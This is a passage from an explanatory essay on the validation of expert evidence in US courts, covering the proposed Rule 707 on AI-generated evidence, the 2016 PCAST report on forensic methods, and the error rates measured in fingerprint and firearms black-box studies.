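Some critics thought the rule unnecessary. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already cover sophisticated computer analysis. The Justice Department said the problem had yet to appear in court and that judges could already insist on an expert. But Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished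 software that copies a phone's contents from an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and infers how people are connected. Copying the phone may not require an expert, but an expert would normally draw those inferences.

If the problem is as rare as the department believes, a rule confined to it would seldom apply and would impose little burden. The objections to the rule's scope are harder to answer. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that "machine-generated" could cover location data and surveillance footage that courts admit every day. Others feared that poorer litigants would have to hire experts they could not afford.

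Some critics instead thought the rule was too lenient. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence, and several commenters thought it offered a way to avoid calling an expert. But the American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to get around the safeguards for human experts, according to its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*.

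One submission in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) called for separate standards for machines, because Rule 702 is worded for human experts. The committee's reporter, who drafts its proposals, resisted this because the same AI output would then have to meet different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

### The validation that Rule 707 would have required

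In May 2026 the committee settled on a revised draft to study further. The draft replaced "machine-generated" with a statutory definition of artificial intelligence, dropped the exemption for simple instruments and required notice to the other side. In response to the complaint about leniency, it would ordinarily require a party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though in exceptional circumstances the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

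The draft rule itself only repeats the four requirements of Rule 702. The detail is in an explanatory note, which suggests what a judge should consider:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
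- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it
- whether the opposing party has enough information about how and why the system works

If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the note advises judges to find in most cases that its reliability has not been proved. The party offering the evidence can still overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by showing, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. It seems right to put measured error rates ahead of explanations, because a plausible explanation of how a system works does not guarantee that it works well, and people can measure the errors of a system they do not understand.

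The note does not define a low rate of error, however, or distinguish false positives from false negatives. Suppose a facial recognition system wrongly matches different people once in every 10,000 comparisons. A false match is unlikely if police compare an image of a robber with a photograph of one suspect, but they should expect about 200 false matches if they search a database of 2 million photographs. An accurate validation study of one-to-one comparisons would badly understate the risk of a false match in the database search. A judge could catch the mistake by asking whether the circumstances were similar, but would have to know that database size matters. The Uniform Guidelines are much more specific about what a validation report must contain.

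### Where the proposal stood in late 2026

Furman's committee recommended no action on Rule 707 in May, and Proskauer reports that its parent committee sent the proposal back for more study in June. The next step was a conference with technical experts and lawyers at the committee's 15 October meeting in Boston. One question for the conference was whether the rule was necessary at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that had campaigned for the 2023 amendment. By autumn, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

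The revised draft would need a second round of public comment. The committee calculated in May that a related rule on deepfakes could not take effect before December 2028 even if it was published that summer. On the same timetable, a version of Rule 707 published in summer 2027 could not take effect before December 2029.

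## How the 2016 PCAST report turned validity into measured error rates

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a method's error rate, but in most fields of forensic comparison nobody had measured it properly. In 2015 President Obama asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers from outside the government, whether science could do more to ensure that forensic evidence was valid. PCAST answered in its 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*.

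By 2016, DNA testing had exonerated 342 convicted people, and in many of their cases an expert had wrongly told jurors that hairs, bullets or bite marks pointed strongly to the defendant. Eric Lander, a geneticist, led the working group of six scientists and engineers, none of them a forensic examiner. The group took evidence from examiners and the FBI Laboratory, and legal advice from a panel that included nine current or former federal judges. John Butler of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, summed up the issue in Physics Today's *Courtroom forensic evidence often lacks scientific validity, report finds* (2016): "Do you have data to support your claims?"

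### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST defined a method as having foundational validity if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner tends to get the same result twice, reproducible if different examiners tend to get the same result, and accurate if examiners are usually right both when two samples share a source and when they don't. PCAST used "reliability" to mean all three together, which is broader than the word's meaning in statistics.

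Validity as applied concerns one examiner in one case. The examiner must have shown in tests that she can get the right answer, must have followed the method, and must not claim more certainty than the studies support. If the studies used fairly clear fingerprints and the print in the case is a smudge from a steering wheel, the measured error rate does not apply to that smudge, even though the method may have foundational validity. Foundational validity and validity as applied correspond to Rule 702's requirements of a reliable method and a reliable application.

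Laboratories already gave examiners proficiency tests, but these were weak evidence of skill. The president of the leading US testing firm said in 2015 that "easy tests are favored by the community". PCAST wanted laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework, because people behave differently when they know they are being tested. It accepted that this was not yet realistic everywhere.

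Measuring an examiner's error rate is simpler than establishing validity in employment law, where a supervisor's rating is a disputable measure of job performance. A fingerprint either came from a particular finger or did not, and researchers who made the print themselves know which, so they can mark an examiner right or wrong.

### How a black-box study works

In ordinary DNA analysis, the laboratory follows rules precise enough for scientists to test each step separately. Fingerprint and firearms examiners rely much more on judgement to choose which features matter and decide how much similarity is enough. Nobody can inspect that judgement directly, so a black-box study measures whether examiners' conclusions are accurate without considering how they reached them, as the National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* explains.

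The FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published the best-known example in 2011. They assembled 744 pairs of fingerprints, each with a latent print, the kind a finger leaves on an object, and a print taken under controlled conditions. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. To make the different-finger pairs, the researchers searched the FBI's database and picked one of the closest wrong candidates, because a database search could bring an innocent person under suspicion this way. Each of 169 examiners then judged about 100 pairs as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive.

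PCAST set conditions for any study meant to establish foundational validity:

- The researchers know the true answers, and neither the examiners nor the people they deal with do.
- The samples are numerous and resemble those in real cases, in quality and in the populations they come from.
- The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance.
- People with no stake in the outcome conduct or oversee the study.
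- Other scientists can get the data, software and results.
- More than one group of researchers reaches similar conclusions.

Small departures from realism can greatly change the error rate a study measures. In some firearms studies, the correct gun was always among the options, so an examiner could succeed by picking the closest match. In real cases, the correct gun may be missing. PCAST found that studies with this "closed-set" design had underestimated false positives by a factor of more than 100.

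### Why experience cannot replace an error rate

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to an error rate of one in 11 million. The FBI had made about 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake. That rate would be right only if the FBI knew of every mistake it had made.

PCAST held that experience, certification, professional codes and confidence cannot establish validity either. Researchers in Australia showed 15 forensic dentists six injuries and asked whether each was a bite mark. Living victims had confirmed that five of the six were bites. The dentists disagreed widely about all six, and those with the most experience tended to have the widest range of opinions.

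Experience has some value. In another Australian study, 37 fingerprint experts did much better than 37 novices. But researchers had to test them to show this, and a test can also measure how often the experts are wrong.

Some fingerprint examiners compared themselves to doctors, who often rely on experience to treat patients when there is no good study. PCAST (2017), in an addendum answering its critics, replied that a doctor, unlike an examiner testifying against a defendant, acts with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit, and that no rule of evidence requires a doctor's methods to be reliable.

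### The verdict on each method

| Method | Evidence | Foundational validity |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from one person, or a simple mixture of two | Tests of each step, and population data on chance matches | Yes |
| DNA from complex mixtures | Tests of some software, mostly on mixtures of up to three people | Only within the tested range |
| Fingerprints | Two well-designed black-box studies | Yes, but with a substantial false positive rate |
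| Firearms | One well-designed black-box study | Not yet |
| Footwear, when linked to one particular shoe | No suitable studies | No |
| Bite marks | A few studies, with high error rates | No, and unlikely to achieve it |

Even DNA analysis, the strongest method on this list, can produce errors. Two unrelated people are extremely unlikely to share a full DNA profile, but laboratories can swap or contaminate samples, and PCAST thought such human errors might be hundreds of times more common than chance matches. An expert who quotes only the probability of a chance match therefore leaves out the larger risk.

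In a complex mixture, the DNA of several people overlaps, and it can be hard to tell how many contributed. PCAST rejected the older way of interpreting these mixtures, in which examiners relied on judgement and simplified calculations. Newer software calculates how much more likely the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if he had not. PCAST accepted some of these programs for mixtures of three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA.

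In a murder case in upstate New York, two programs gave different answers on whether a DNA mixture contained a trace, about 1 per cent, from the defendant. The judge excluded the software evidence because of insufficient validity testing. Mark Perlin, who developed one of the programs, told PCAST that testing was unnecessary because the mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST disagreed because the calculation rests on assumptions about how DNA behaves in the laboratory, and can produce wrong answers if those assumptions are wrong.

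For bite marks, PCAST found error rates that no court should accept. In a 2010 study, researchers used a biting machine to mark live pigs, then showed examiners three sets of teeth. When the teeth that made the mark were not among them, board-certified examiners declared a match 17 per cent of the time. PCAST advised against spending much money trying to make the method valid.

PCAST objected to footwear examiners' testimony, based on nicks and cuts in the sole, that a print came from one particular shoe. Lesley Hammer, a leading researcher in the field, later confirmed that nobody had yet published a test of whether examiners get such matches right. PCAST did not address whether examiners can tell a shoe's size and make.

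PCAST found only one well-designed study of firearms analysis, which estimated a false positive rate of 1 in 66. PCAST wanted a second study from another group before calling the method valid, but left judges to decide whether to admit such analysis in the meantime.

PCAST also looked more briefly at hair comparison. FBI scientists had run DNA tests in 80 cases where examiners had called two hairs indistinguishable, and in 9 of them (11 per cent) the hairs came from different people. The 11 per cent is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not a false positive rate.

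### Calculating the upper bound for fingerprints

In the 2011 FBI study, examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different fingers, an observed rate of 0.17 per cent. In the other black-box study, which the Miami-Dade Police Department completed in 2014, examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 such comparisons, an observed rate of 4.2 per cent.

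Another sample of examiners and prints would have given somewhat different figures. PCAST therefore calculated an upper 95 per cent confidence bound, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the results. For a study with *x* errors in *n* comparisons, it is the rate *p* at which so few errors would occur only one time in twenty:

P(*x* or fewer errors in *n* comparisons, if the true rate is *p*) = 0.05

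For the FBI study, *x* is 6. If examiners made 11.84 errors on average in a study of this size, they would make six or fewer about 5 per cent of the time. The bound is therefore 11.84 / 3,628, or 0.33 per cent (1 in 306). For Miami-Dade, the corresponding average is about 54 errors, so the bound is 54 / 995, or 5.4 per cent (1 in 18). Both bounds match PCAST's figures.

| Study | False positives | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound |
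|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 0.17% (1 in 604) | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 4.2% (1 in 24) | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Miami-Dade, without suspected clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 0.7% (1 in 137) | 1.4% (1 in 73) |
| Australian experts, dissimilar prints | 0 of 444 | 0% | 0.67% (1 in 148) |

A study with no errors has an upper bound above zero on the error rate, because an examiner who sometimes errs can still pass a short test without a mistake. When *x* is zero, the formula becomes (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. After 10 straight correct answers, the true error rate could be as high as 26 per cent, and after 100 it could be 3 per cent. To support a claim of one error in a million, examiners would need about three million comparisons without a mistake.

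PCAST told courts to give jurors the upper bound because it thought the main danger was underestimating false positives, which can lead directly to wrongful convictions. Reporting the bound also stops an expert from presenting a tiny study with no errors as proof that a method never errs. But the bound is not the best estimate of the error rate. In the FBI study, the bound of 1 in 306 was about twice the observed rate, so it would be better to give jurors both figures.

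The bound also accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the comparisons are independent and makes no allowance for differences between a study and real work. PCAST warned that the error rate in casework might be higher, because the examiners in the studies knew they were being tested and because real cases expose examiners to biasing information. In a 2006 experiment, Itiel Dror and colleagues gave each of five examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had matched in a real case years before, but led them to think the prints were from the FBI's notorious mistaken match. Four of the five no longer called them a match.

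The gap between the two fingerprint studies matters more than the gap between either study's estimate and its bound. PCAST's appendix shows how to combine a test result with other evidence. If *B* is the share of same-source pairs that examiners identify divided by the false positive rate, and *O* is the odds against a common source before the comparison, then:

Probability that a declared match is correct = *B* / (*B* + *O*)

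Suppose the other evidence puts the odds at 100 to 1 against the suspect having left the print. Examiners in the FBI study identified 92.5 per cent of same-source pairs. With that rate and the study's false positive rate, *B* is about 560 and a declared match has an 85 per cent chance of being correct. With Miami-Dade's false positive rate instead, *B* is only 22 and the chance is 18 per cent.

Thirty-five of the 42 errors in the Miami-Dade study looked clerical, though the researchers couldn't be certain. PCAST refused to subtract them, because researchers who are allowed to discard errors after seeing the results can make almost any method look good. A clerical error can also lead to a wrongful conviction if nobody catches it. Still, the error rate that leaves these errors out is more useful to a court that wants to know how well examiners compare fingerprints, rather than how carefully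 they record their answers.

### What prosecutors and examiners objected to

Attorney General Loretta Lynch immediately declined to adopt the report's recommendations on what evidence prosecutors should offer, as The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) recounts. The National District Attorneys Association (2016), which represents 2,500 elected and appointed prosecutors, wrote to Obama in November to object to the report's logic.

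The department also said that PCAST had overlooked numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria, and that this discredited the report. PCAST then asked the department and others to name them. It received 26 replies citing more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In late December the department told PCAST that it had no additional studies. PCAST left all its main verdicts unchanged in the addendum.

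Several examiners' groups argued that a subjective method could be validated without black-box studies, but according to PCAST, none identified another way. Research showing that no two fingerprints are identical does not validate fingerprint comparison, because examiners work with smudged and partial impressions and can confuse two that look alike.

A committee of fingerprint specialists made a better point when it warned that if courts insisted on black-box studies, these might use up the limited funds for research into objective methods, which would eventually be more accurate. PCAST agreed about fingerprints, because they already had black-box studies. For fields with none, it suggested that examiners could stop giving testimony based on the subjective method and develop an objective one instead.

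Benjamin Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, objected that the studies left out verification, in which a second examiner checks the first one's work. Verification probably catches many errors, since five of the FBI study's six false positives were on pairs that most other examiners had correctly excluded. The Justice Department had suggested to PCAST multiplying the two examiners' error rates, which would turn 1 in 604 into about 1 in 365,000. That works only if their errors are unrelated, and two people may well make the same mistake on a difficult print. In many laboratories, the second examiner also knows what the first one decided.

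In January 2021, a week before President Trump's first term ended, the Justice Department published a longer rebuttal. By then several courts had cited PCAST when limiting what firearms examiners could say. The department argued that examiners compare patterns by eye and do not measure anything, so the rules of measurement science do not apply to them. It also argued that there is more than one scientifically recognised way to validate a method, whereas PCAST had required methods to meet all of its criteria. Finally, it argued that no single error rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case.

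Critics wanted the statement withdrawn. The Innocence Project (2021) wrote to the acting attorney general in February, and Democracy Forward's *Request for Correction Under the Information Quality Act* (2021) sought a retraction on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists. Temple Law School's *“Trumpian” Forensics* (2021) called the statement an unsigned attack that came four years late.

The argument about measurement is weak, because an examiner's identification is right or wrong whether or not she measured anything, and researchers can count how often she is wrong. The argument about a single error rate is correct, and PCAST had itself reported that accuracy varies with the examiner and probably with the quality of the print. But this variation is a reason to measure more rates. An examiner who doesn't know how often examiners err on prints like the one in the case has little basis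 for expressing confidence in the result.

The complaint about rigidity has more force, though PCAST was less rigid in practice than the department suggested. It wanted people with no stake in the outcome to run the studies, but the FBI helped run one of the two fingerprint studies and the Miami-Dade police ran the other. PCAST also wanted separate groups to reach similar conclusions, but the error rate in the Miami-Dade study was about 25 times the rate in the FBI study. PCAST wrote in its appendix that a false positive rate should certainly be below 5 per cent, and the upper bound on Miami-Dade's rate was above that. PCAST still passed fingerprint comparison, yet it failed firearms comparison, which had one study, run by an independent laboratory, with a lower error rate than Miami-Dade's.

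PCAST could reply that two imperfect studies show how much results vary between studies, which one good study cannot do. Preferring two studies for that reason is scientifically reasonable, but it makes "foundationally valid" a matter of degree, and PCAST reported it as a yes or no. A judge can learn more from the error rates and the conditions under which researchers obtained them than from the label.

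### What later studies found

The FBI's current fingerprint database is larger than the one behind the 2011 study and better at finding near matches, which could make false identifications more likely. Hicklin, Richetelli, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested 156 examiners on pairs drawn from searches of the current database. Each examiner received 80 pairs from different fingers and 20 from the same finger.

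| Examiner's answer | Same finger | Different fingers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print of no value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

If we count only identifications and exclusions, as PCAST did, the false positive rate was roughly 0.3 per cent and the false negative rate about 6 per cent. The false positive rate is much closer to the FBI's 2011 result than to Miami-Dade's, and the researchers found no evidence that the new database had increased false identifications. Other statisticians can check the analysis because the participants' responses are public, as To and Cuellar (2026) point out in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*.

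One participant made most of the false identifications. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on who takes part, and a bound that treats every comparison as independent will be too narrow. The average is also a poor guide to a particular examiner's accuracy, which supports PCAST's demand for individual testing. No two examiners made the same false identification, so independent checking would probably have caught these errors. But different examiners repeated 15 per cent of the false exclusions, so checking would catch missed matches less reliably.

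PCAST had also asked for error rates at different levels of print quality. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre, summarised results for 373 test prints that software had graded as good, bad or ugly. Examiners judged 67.7 per cent of the good prints correctly and 4.5 per cent wrongly. They judged 31 per cent of the ugly prints correctly and 16.7 per cent wrongly, and most of their other answers on ugly prints were inconclusive. An average error rate would therefore be misleading in a case that depends on a poor print.

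PCAST recommended that NIST, which has no stake in prosecutions, evaluate forensic methods every year. NIST has since published occasional "scientific foundation reviews". In 2023 its reviewers concluded that bite mark analysis lacks a sufficient scientific foundation, partly because research does not show that human front teeth are unique or that skin records their pattern accurately. A NIST team led by Butler was more cautious than PCAST about complex DNA mixtures. In a 2021 draft, the team found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliably laboratories interpreted these mixtures, even when they used the newer software.

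## Firearms comparison and the dispute over inconclusive answers

PCAST put the false positive rate for firearms examiners at 1 in 66, but it excluded the third of comparisons between different guns that examiners had called inconclusive. Counting those answers as correct would have made the rate 1 in 99, while counting them as errors would have made it more than 1 in 3.

### How examiners compare marks

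When a gun fires, the firing pin dents the base of the cartridge, and grooves in the barrel scratch the bullet. An examiner first checks class characteristics, such as calibre and the number of grooves, which many guns share. If these differ, the examiner can rule the gun out. If they agree, the examiner uses a comparison microscope to look for individual characteristics, which are small marks left by random imperfections, wear or damage in the gun.

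Most US examiners follow the rules of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE). They may declare an identification when two sets of marks are in "sufficient agreement", meaning it is practically impossible for another tool to have made the mark. AFTE sets no minimum number of matching features. According to *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* (2023), a review of more than a century of case law, critics have repeatedly called this standard circular.

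An examiner can also answer "elimination", "unsuitable" or "inconclusive". AFTE divides inconclusive answers into three grades: A leans towards identification, B leans neither way, and C leans towards elimination.

### Three error rates from one experiment

The experiment PCAST relied on came from the Ames Laboratory, a Department of Energy laboratory in Iowa. Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, used cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols. They sent each examiner 15 sets, each with three cases from one gun and a fourth to compare with them. In five sets the fourth case came from the same gun, and in ten it came from another Ruger of the same model. The 218 examiners who replied gave these answers:

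| True source | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

The false positive rate depends on what one does with the 735 inconclusive answers:

- Left out: 22 / (22 + 1,421) = 1.5 per cent
- Counted as correct: 22 / 2,178 = 1.0 per cent
- Counted as errors: (22 + 735) / 2,178 = 34.8 per cent

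Baldwin and colleagues did not count inconclusive answers as errors, because AFTE's rules allow them when the marks are too poor for a decision. But poor marks can't explain most of the 735 inconclusive answers. Examiners judged only 2.3 per cent of the known cartridge cases unsuitable for comparison. Poor marks should also have affected same-gun and different-gun sets about equally, but examiners answered "inconclusive" for 1 per cent of the same-gun sets and 34 per cent of the different-gun sets.

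Differences in practice explain more. On the ten different-gun sets, 96 examiners never answered "inconclusive" and 45 always did. Some examiners thought they could not eliminate a gun when all the cartridges were of the same type and had been fired from the same model of gun, so "inconclusive" was the only way they could report that they had not found a match.

### The case for each scoring rule

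Examiners defend the inconclusive answer as the honest response to inadequate evidence. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021), which reports on a second, larger study by Ames and FBI researchers, makes this argument. A gun doesn't mark every bullet equally well, and wear, fouling or damage can leave too little to compare. An examiner who guesses in such a case does a worse job than one who declines to answer.

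If inconclusive answers never count as errors, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" to everything has a perfect record. In 2020, the psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed counting an inconclusive answer as an error when it does not meet established criteria, for example because the marks were good enough for a decision. This is sensible in principle, but it requires someone to decide which marks were good enough. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes a laboratory that bought two copies of the same proficiency test. Although the bullets came from the same guns, the marks in one copy supported definite answers and those in the other did not. The right answer can therefore depend on which copy of the test an examiner receives.

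Other researchers would leave inconclusive answers out of the total when calculating error rates. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) argued that a study of handwriting examiners should have done so, because answers that contain no judgement don't help measure how often examiners' judgements are wrong. Leaving them out raised the study's false positive rate from 3.1 to 3.6 per cent.

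*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2020) distinguishes the examiner's errors from those of the whole process. A badly marked bullet is not the examiner's fault, but the process has still failed to establish whether it came from the gun. The paper also reports that examiners in some regions gave inconclusive answers much more often when the evidence came from a different gun. This imbalance can hurt defendants, because a reported mismatch can help free an innocent person (Cramer, 2023, *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*), and an examiner who sees a mismatch but reports "inconclusive" withholds that help.

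Each rule measures something different, and a juror cannot learn from any one of the three rates how much an identification proves. A juror can learn this from the ratio in PCAST's appendix, which divides the rate of correct identifications by the rate of false ones and doesn't require classifying inconclusive answers as right or wrong. In the first Ames study those rates were 98.6 and 1.0 per cent, so an identification was about 98 times as likely when the guns were the same as when they were different. If the other evidence put the odds at 100 to 1 against the defendant's gun being the right one, an identification would raise the probability that it was to about 49 per cent.

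By the same method, an inconclusive answer in that study was 33 times more likely if the guns were different than if they were the same. An inconclusive answer was therefore fairly strong evidence for the defence, although a juror would naturally take "inconclusive" to mean that the comparison showed nothing.

These figures apply to casework only if examiners answer the same way there. Undark (2026) reports that earlier work suggested examiners chose "inconclusive" more often in formal studies than in casework. If 5 per cent of the 735 inconclusive answers would have been identifications in a real case, the share of different-gun comparisons ending in a false identification would rise from 1.0 to 2.7 per cent.

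### The second Ames study

The FBI paid for the second study, which tested bullets as well as cartridge cases. The researchers excluded FBI examiners to avoid a conflict of interest, but FBI staff fired the guns and helped write up the results. The guns were made by Beretta, Ruger and Jimenez, and most had consecutively made parts, which can leave similar marks. The cartridge cases were steel, which many examiners thought took marks less well than brass. Volunteers received up to six packets, each with 15 comparisons of bullets and 15 of cartridge cases. The accuracy results come from 8,640 comparisons by 173 examiners.

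Chumbley and colleagues estimated false positive rates of 0.66 per cent for bullets and 0.93 per cent for cartridge cases, using a model that allows each examiner a different error rate. The false negative rates were 2.9 and 1.9 per cent. All these estimates include inconclusive answers in the total but not among the errors. The simple proportions from the two studies show how much the scoring rule matters:

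| Items from different guns | Inconclusives left out | Counted as correct | Counted as errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First study, cartridge cases | 1.5% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Second study, cartridge cases | 1.9% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Second study, bullets | 2.0% | 0.7% | 66.2% |

*Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues, 2024) recommends a procedure that the Food and Drug Administration suggests for medical tests. Researchers calculate the error rates twice, counting every inconclusive answer first as an identification and then as an elimination. For false positives, the first calculation gives the last column of the table and the second gives the column before it. The procedure is transparent, but its upper figure assumes that every examiner who gave an inconclusive answer would otherwise have made a false identification.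 Only 268 of the 1,861 inconclusive answers on bullets from different guns leaned towards identification, while 745 leaned towards elimination. If only those 268 of the inconclusive answers count as errors, the false-positive rate is about 10 per cent.

Participants said they were cautious because they didn't have the gun to fire more test shots and didn't know how many shots separated the samples. One was "very confident" that two items came from different guns but still hesitated to report an elimination. An examiner who had the gun might well give more definite answers, so the share of inconclusive answers in the study is a poor guide to casework.

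### When examiners saw the same items again

The researchers also sent some packets out a second time, to the same examiner or to another, without telling them. Monson, Smith and Peters (2023), in *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners*, reported how often the two answers agreed, averaged over bullets and cartridge cases:

| | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---:|---:|
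| Same examiner, second time | 78.3% | 64.5% |
| Another examiner | 67.3% | 36.5% |

The three FBI authors pointed out that this agreement was better than chance. They considered the decisions trustworthy because examiners rarely matched items from different guns or ruled out a match between items from the same gun. The original 2020 report on the study had also treated agreement above chance as a sign of consistency. Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, objected that beating chance is a very low standard. In the pooled results for bullets from different guns, examiners would have agreed with themselves about 28 per cent of the time if their second answers had been unrelated to their first. They agreed 65 per cent of the time, only about halfway from chance to perfect consistency.

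Many of the disagreements were between grades of "inconclusive", and these disagreements may matter little in court. When Dorfman and Valliant treated the three grades as one answer, examiners still contradicted themselves on about one in six bullet comparisons.

False identifications were especially unlikely to be repeated. Examiners looked twice at 1,855 sets of bullets from different guns. They declared an identification at least once for 26 sets, but both times for only 2. This is partly reassuring, because it suggests that a second look by someone who doesn't know the first answer would catch many false identifications. But it also means an examiner's confidence on one occasion is weak evidence that she would reach the same conclusion again.

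### Who took part, and with which guns

The examiners in both studies were volunteers, and many dropped out. In the first study, 284 enrolled and 218 returned answers. In the second, 250 received packets, 173 returned the first one, and 105 stayed long enough for the repeat comparisons. Examiners who doubt their skill may be less likely to volunteer or finish. If the 77 who never returned a packet had done so and made false identifications at three times the rate of the others, the second study's false identification rate for cartridge cases would have been about 1.5 per cent instead of 0.9.

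The small number of guns is a less obvious problem. In the second study, the share of correct eliminations for cartridge cases ranged from 26 to 86 per cent depending on which Beretta the researchers used. Cuellar and colleagues calculate that accounting for this variation raises the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for false positives from the published 1.6 per cent to at least 18 per cent. Thirty-seven guns are too few to rule out that certain pairs regularly mislead examiners, though Cuellar and colleagues don't claim that the true rate is anywhere near 18 per cent.

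Cuellar and colleagues examined 28 studies and concluded that none could establish the method's validity, because all had serious flaws in design or analysis. They are right that the flaws limit the precision of the results and how far they apply to casework. The studies are still informative, because examiners who could not tell guns apart would not have declared a match for 99 per cent of same-gun sets and only 1 per cent of different-gun sets. Chumbley and colleagues also argue that their samples were harder than usual, which would make their study's error rates higher than those in casework.

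Outside researchers could settle some of this by analysing the individual answers. *A call for open science in forensics* criticises the opposition to releasing the raw data from a publicly funded project whose results have helped to convict people. The original report on the second study appeared online in early 2021 and was withdrawn later that year, but lawyers continued to use it in court.

### What the courts have done

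US courts accepted firearms comparison almost automatically from the 1930s on. In *United States v. Green* (2005), federal judge Nancy Gertner of Boston let an examiner describe a match but not claim that it excluded every other gun in the world. She noted that every court since *Daubert* had admitted such testimony.

Challenges to firearms testimony multiplied after PCAST's report, but most failed. CSAFE's database *Caselaw discussing Firearms Expert Testimony* includes rulings by appeals courts in Kentucky (2020) and Massachusetts (2021) that upheld the admission of firearms identifications. In *United States v. Felix* (2022), a federal judge in the Virgin Islands heard from Scurich and James Hamby, who has published studies of examiners' accuracy. According to AFTE's *Court Citations*, she agreed with earlier rulings that the method is testable, sufficiently peer reviewed and generally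 accepted.

Other judges have admitted the testimony but limited its wording. In *United States v. Tibbs* (2019), Judge Todd Edelman of the District of Columbia's Superior Court heard research scientists explain why the studies did not show low error rates. He ruled that the examiner could say only that the gun "cannot be excluded" as the source of a cartridge case. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's Supreme Court limited examiners to saying whether bullets or cartridge cases are consistent or inconsistent with those known to come from a particular gun. In *People v. Ross* (2020), a New York judge went further and allowed opinions only on class characteristics.

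The case law review behind *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* found that more than half of the rulings in its database came after 2009. This count reflects how often judges wrote about the subject, not how often they limited or excluded testimony, and it omits trials in which the defence never objected. The dispute was still reaching appeals courts in 2025, when *Amicus Curiae Brief 1*, filed in Iowa, cited both Dror and Scurich's criticism and the second Ames study.

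### What limited wording fixes

Limits on wording stop examiners from claiming more than the studies support. Since 2020 the Justice Department has barred federal examiners from claiming a zero error rate or a "reasonable degree" of certainty. Wording can also influence jurors' verdicts, as "cannot be excluded" did in an experiment reported in *Judging Firearms Evidence* (Garrett, Tucker and Scurich, 2024).

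But "cannot be excluded" can mean either an identification or an inconclusive answer. In the second Ames study, examiners did not exclude the wrong gun in 66 per cent of bullet comparisons and the right gun in 97 per cent. Taken literally, the phrase is almost worthless as evidence, because it is only about 1.5 times as likely to be true of the right gun as of the wrong one. Examiners were about 109 times as likely to make an identification when comparing a bullet with the right gun as with the wrong one. A juror who hears only the phrase can't tell which conclusion the examiner reached, and may give the evidence far too little weight or far too much.

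Testimony would be more informative if the examiner could report the identification along with the rates of correct and false identifications in the best studies and how those studies differ from the case. A judge who thinks the studies are too weak for that should exclude the opinion, because vaguer wording doesn't make the method more accurate.

Limited wording also does not account for differences between examiners. Five of the 218 participants in the first Ames study made 20 of its 22 false identifications. In *United States v. Cloud*, the judge found one of two examiners unqualified to testify, stressing that the examiner had failed a proficiency test.

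## How drunk-driving law made a breath reading the offence

Jurors decide how much a firearms examiner's opinion proves, but under a per se drunk-driving law, the number from a breath machine is itself what the prosecution has to prove.

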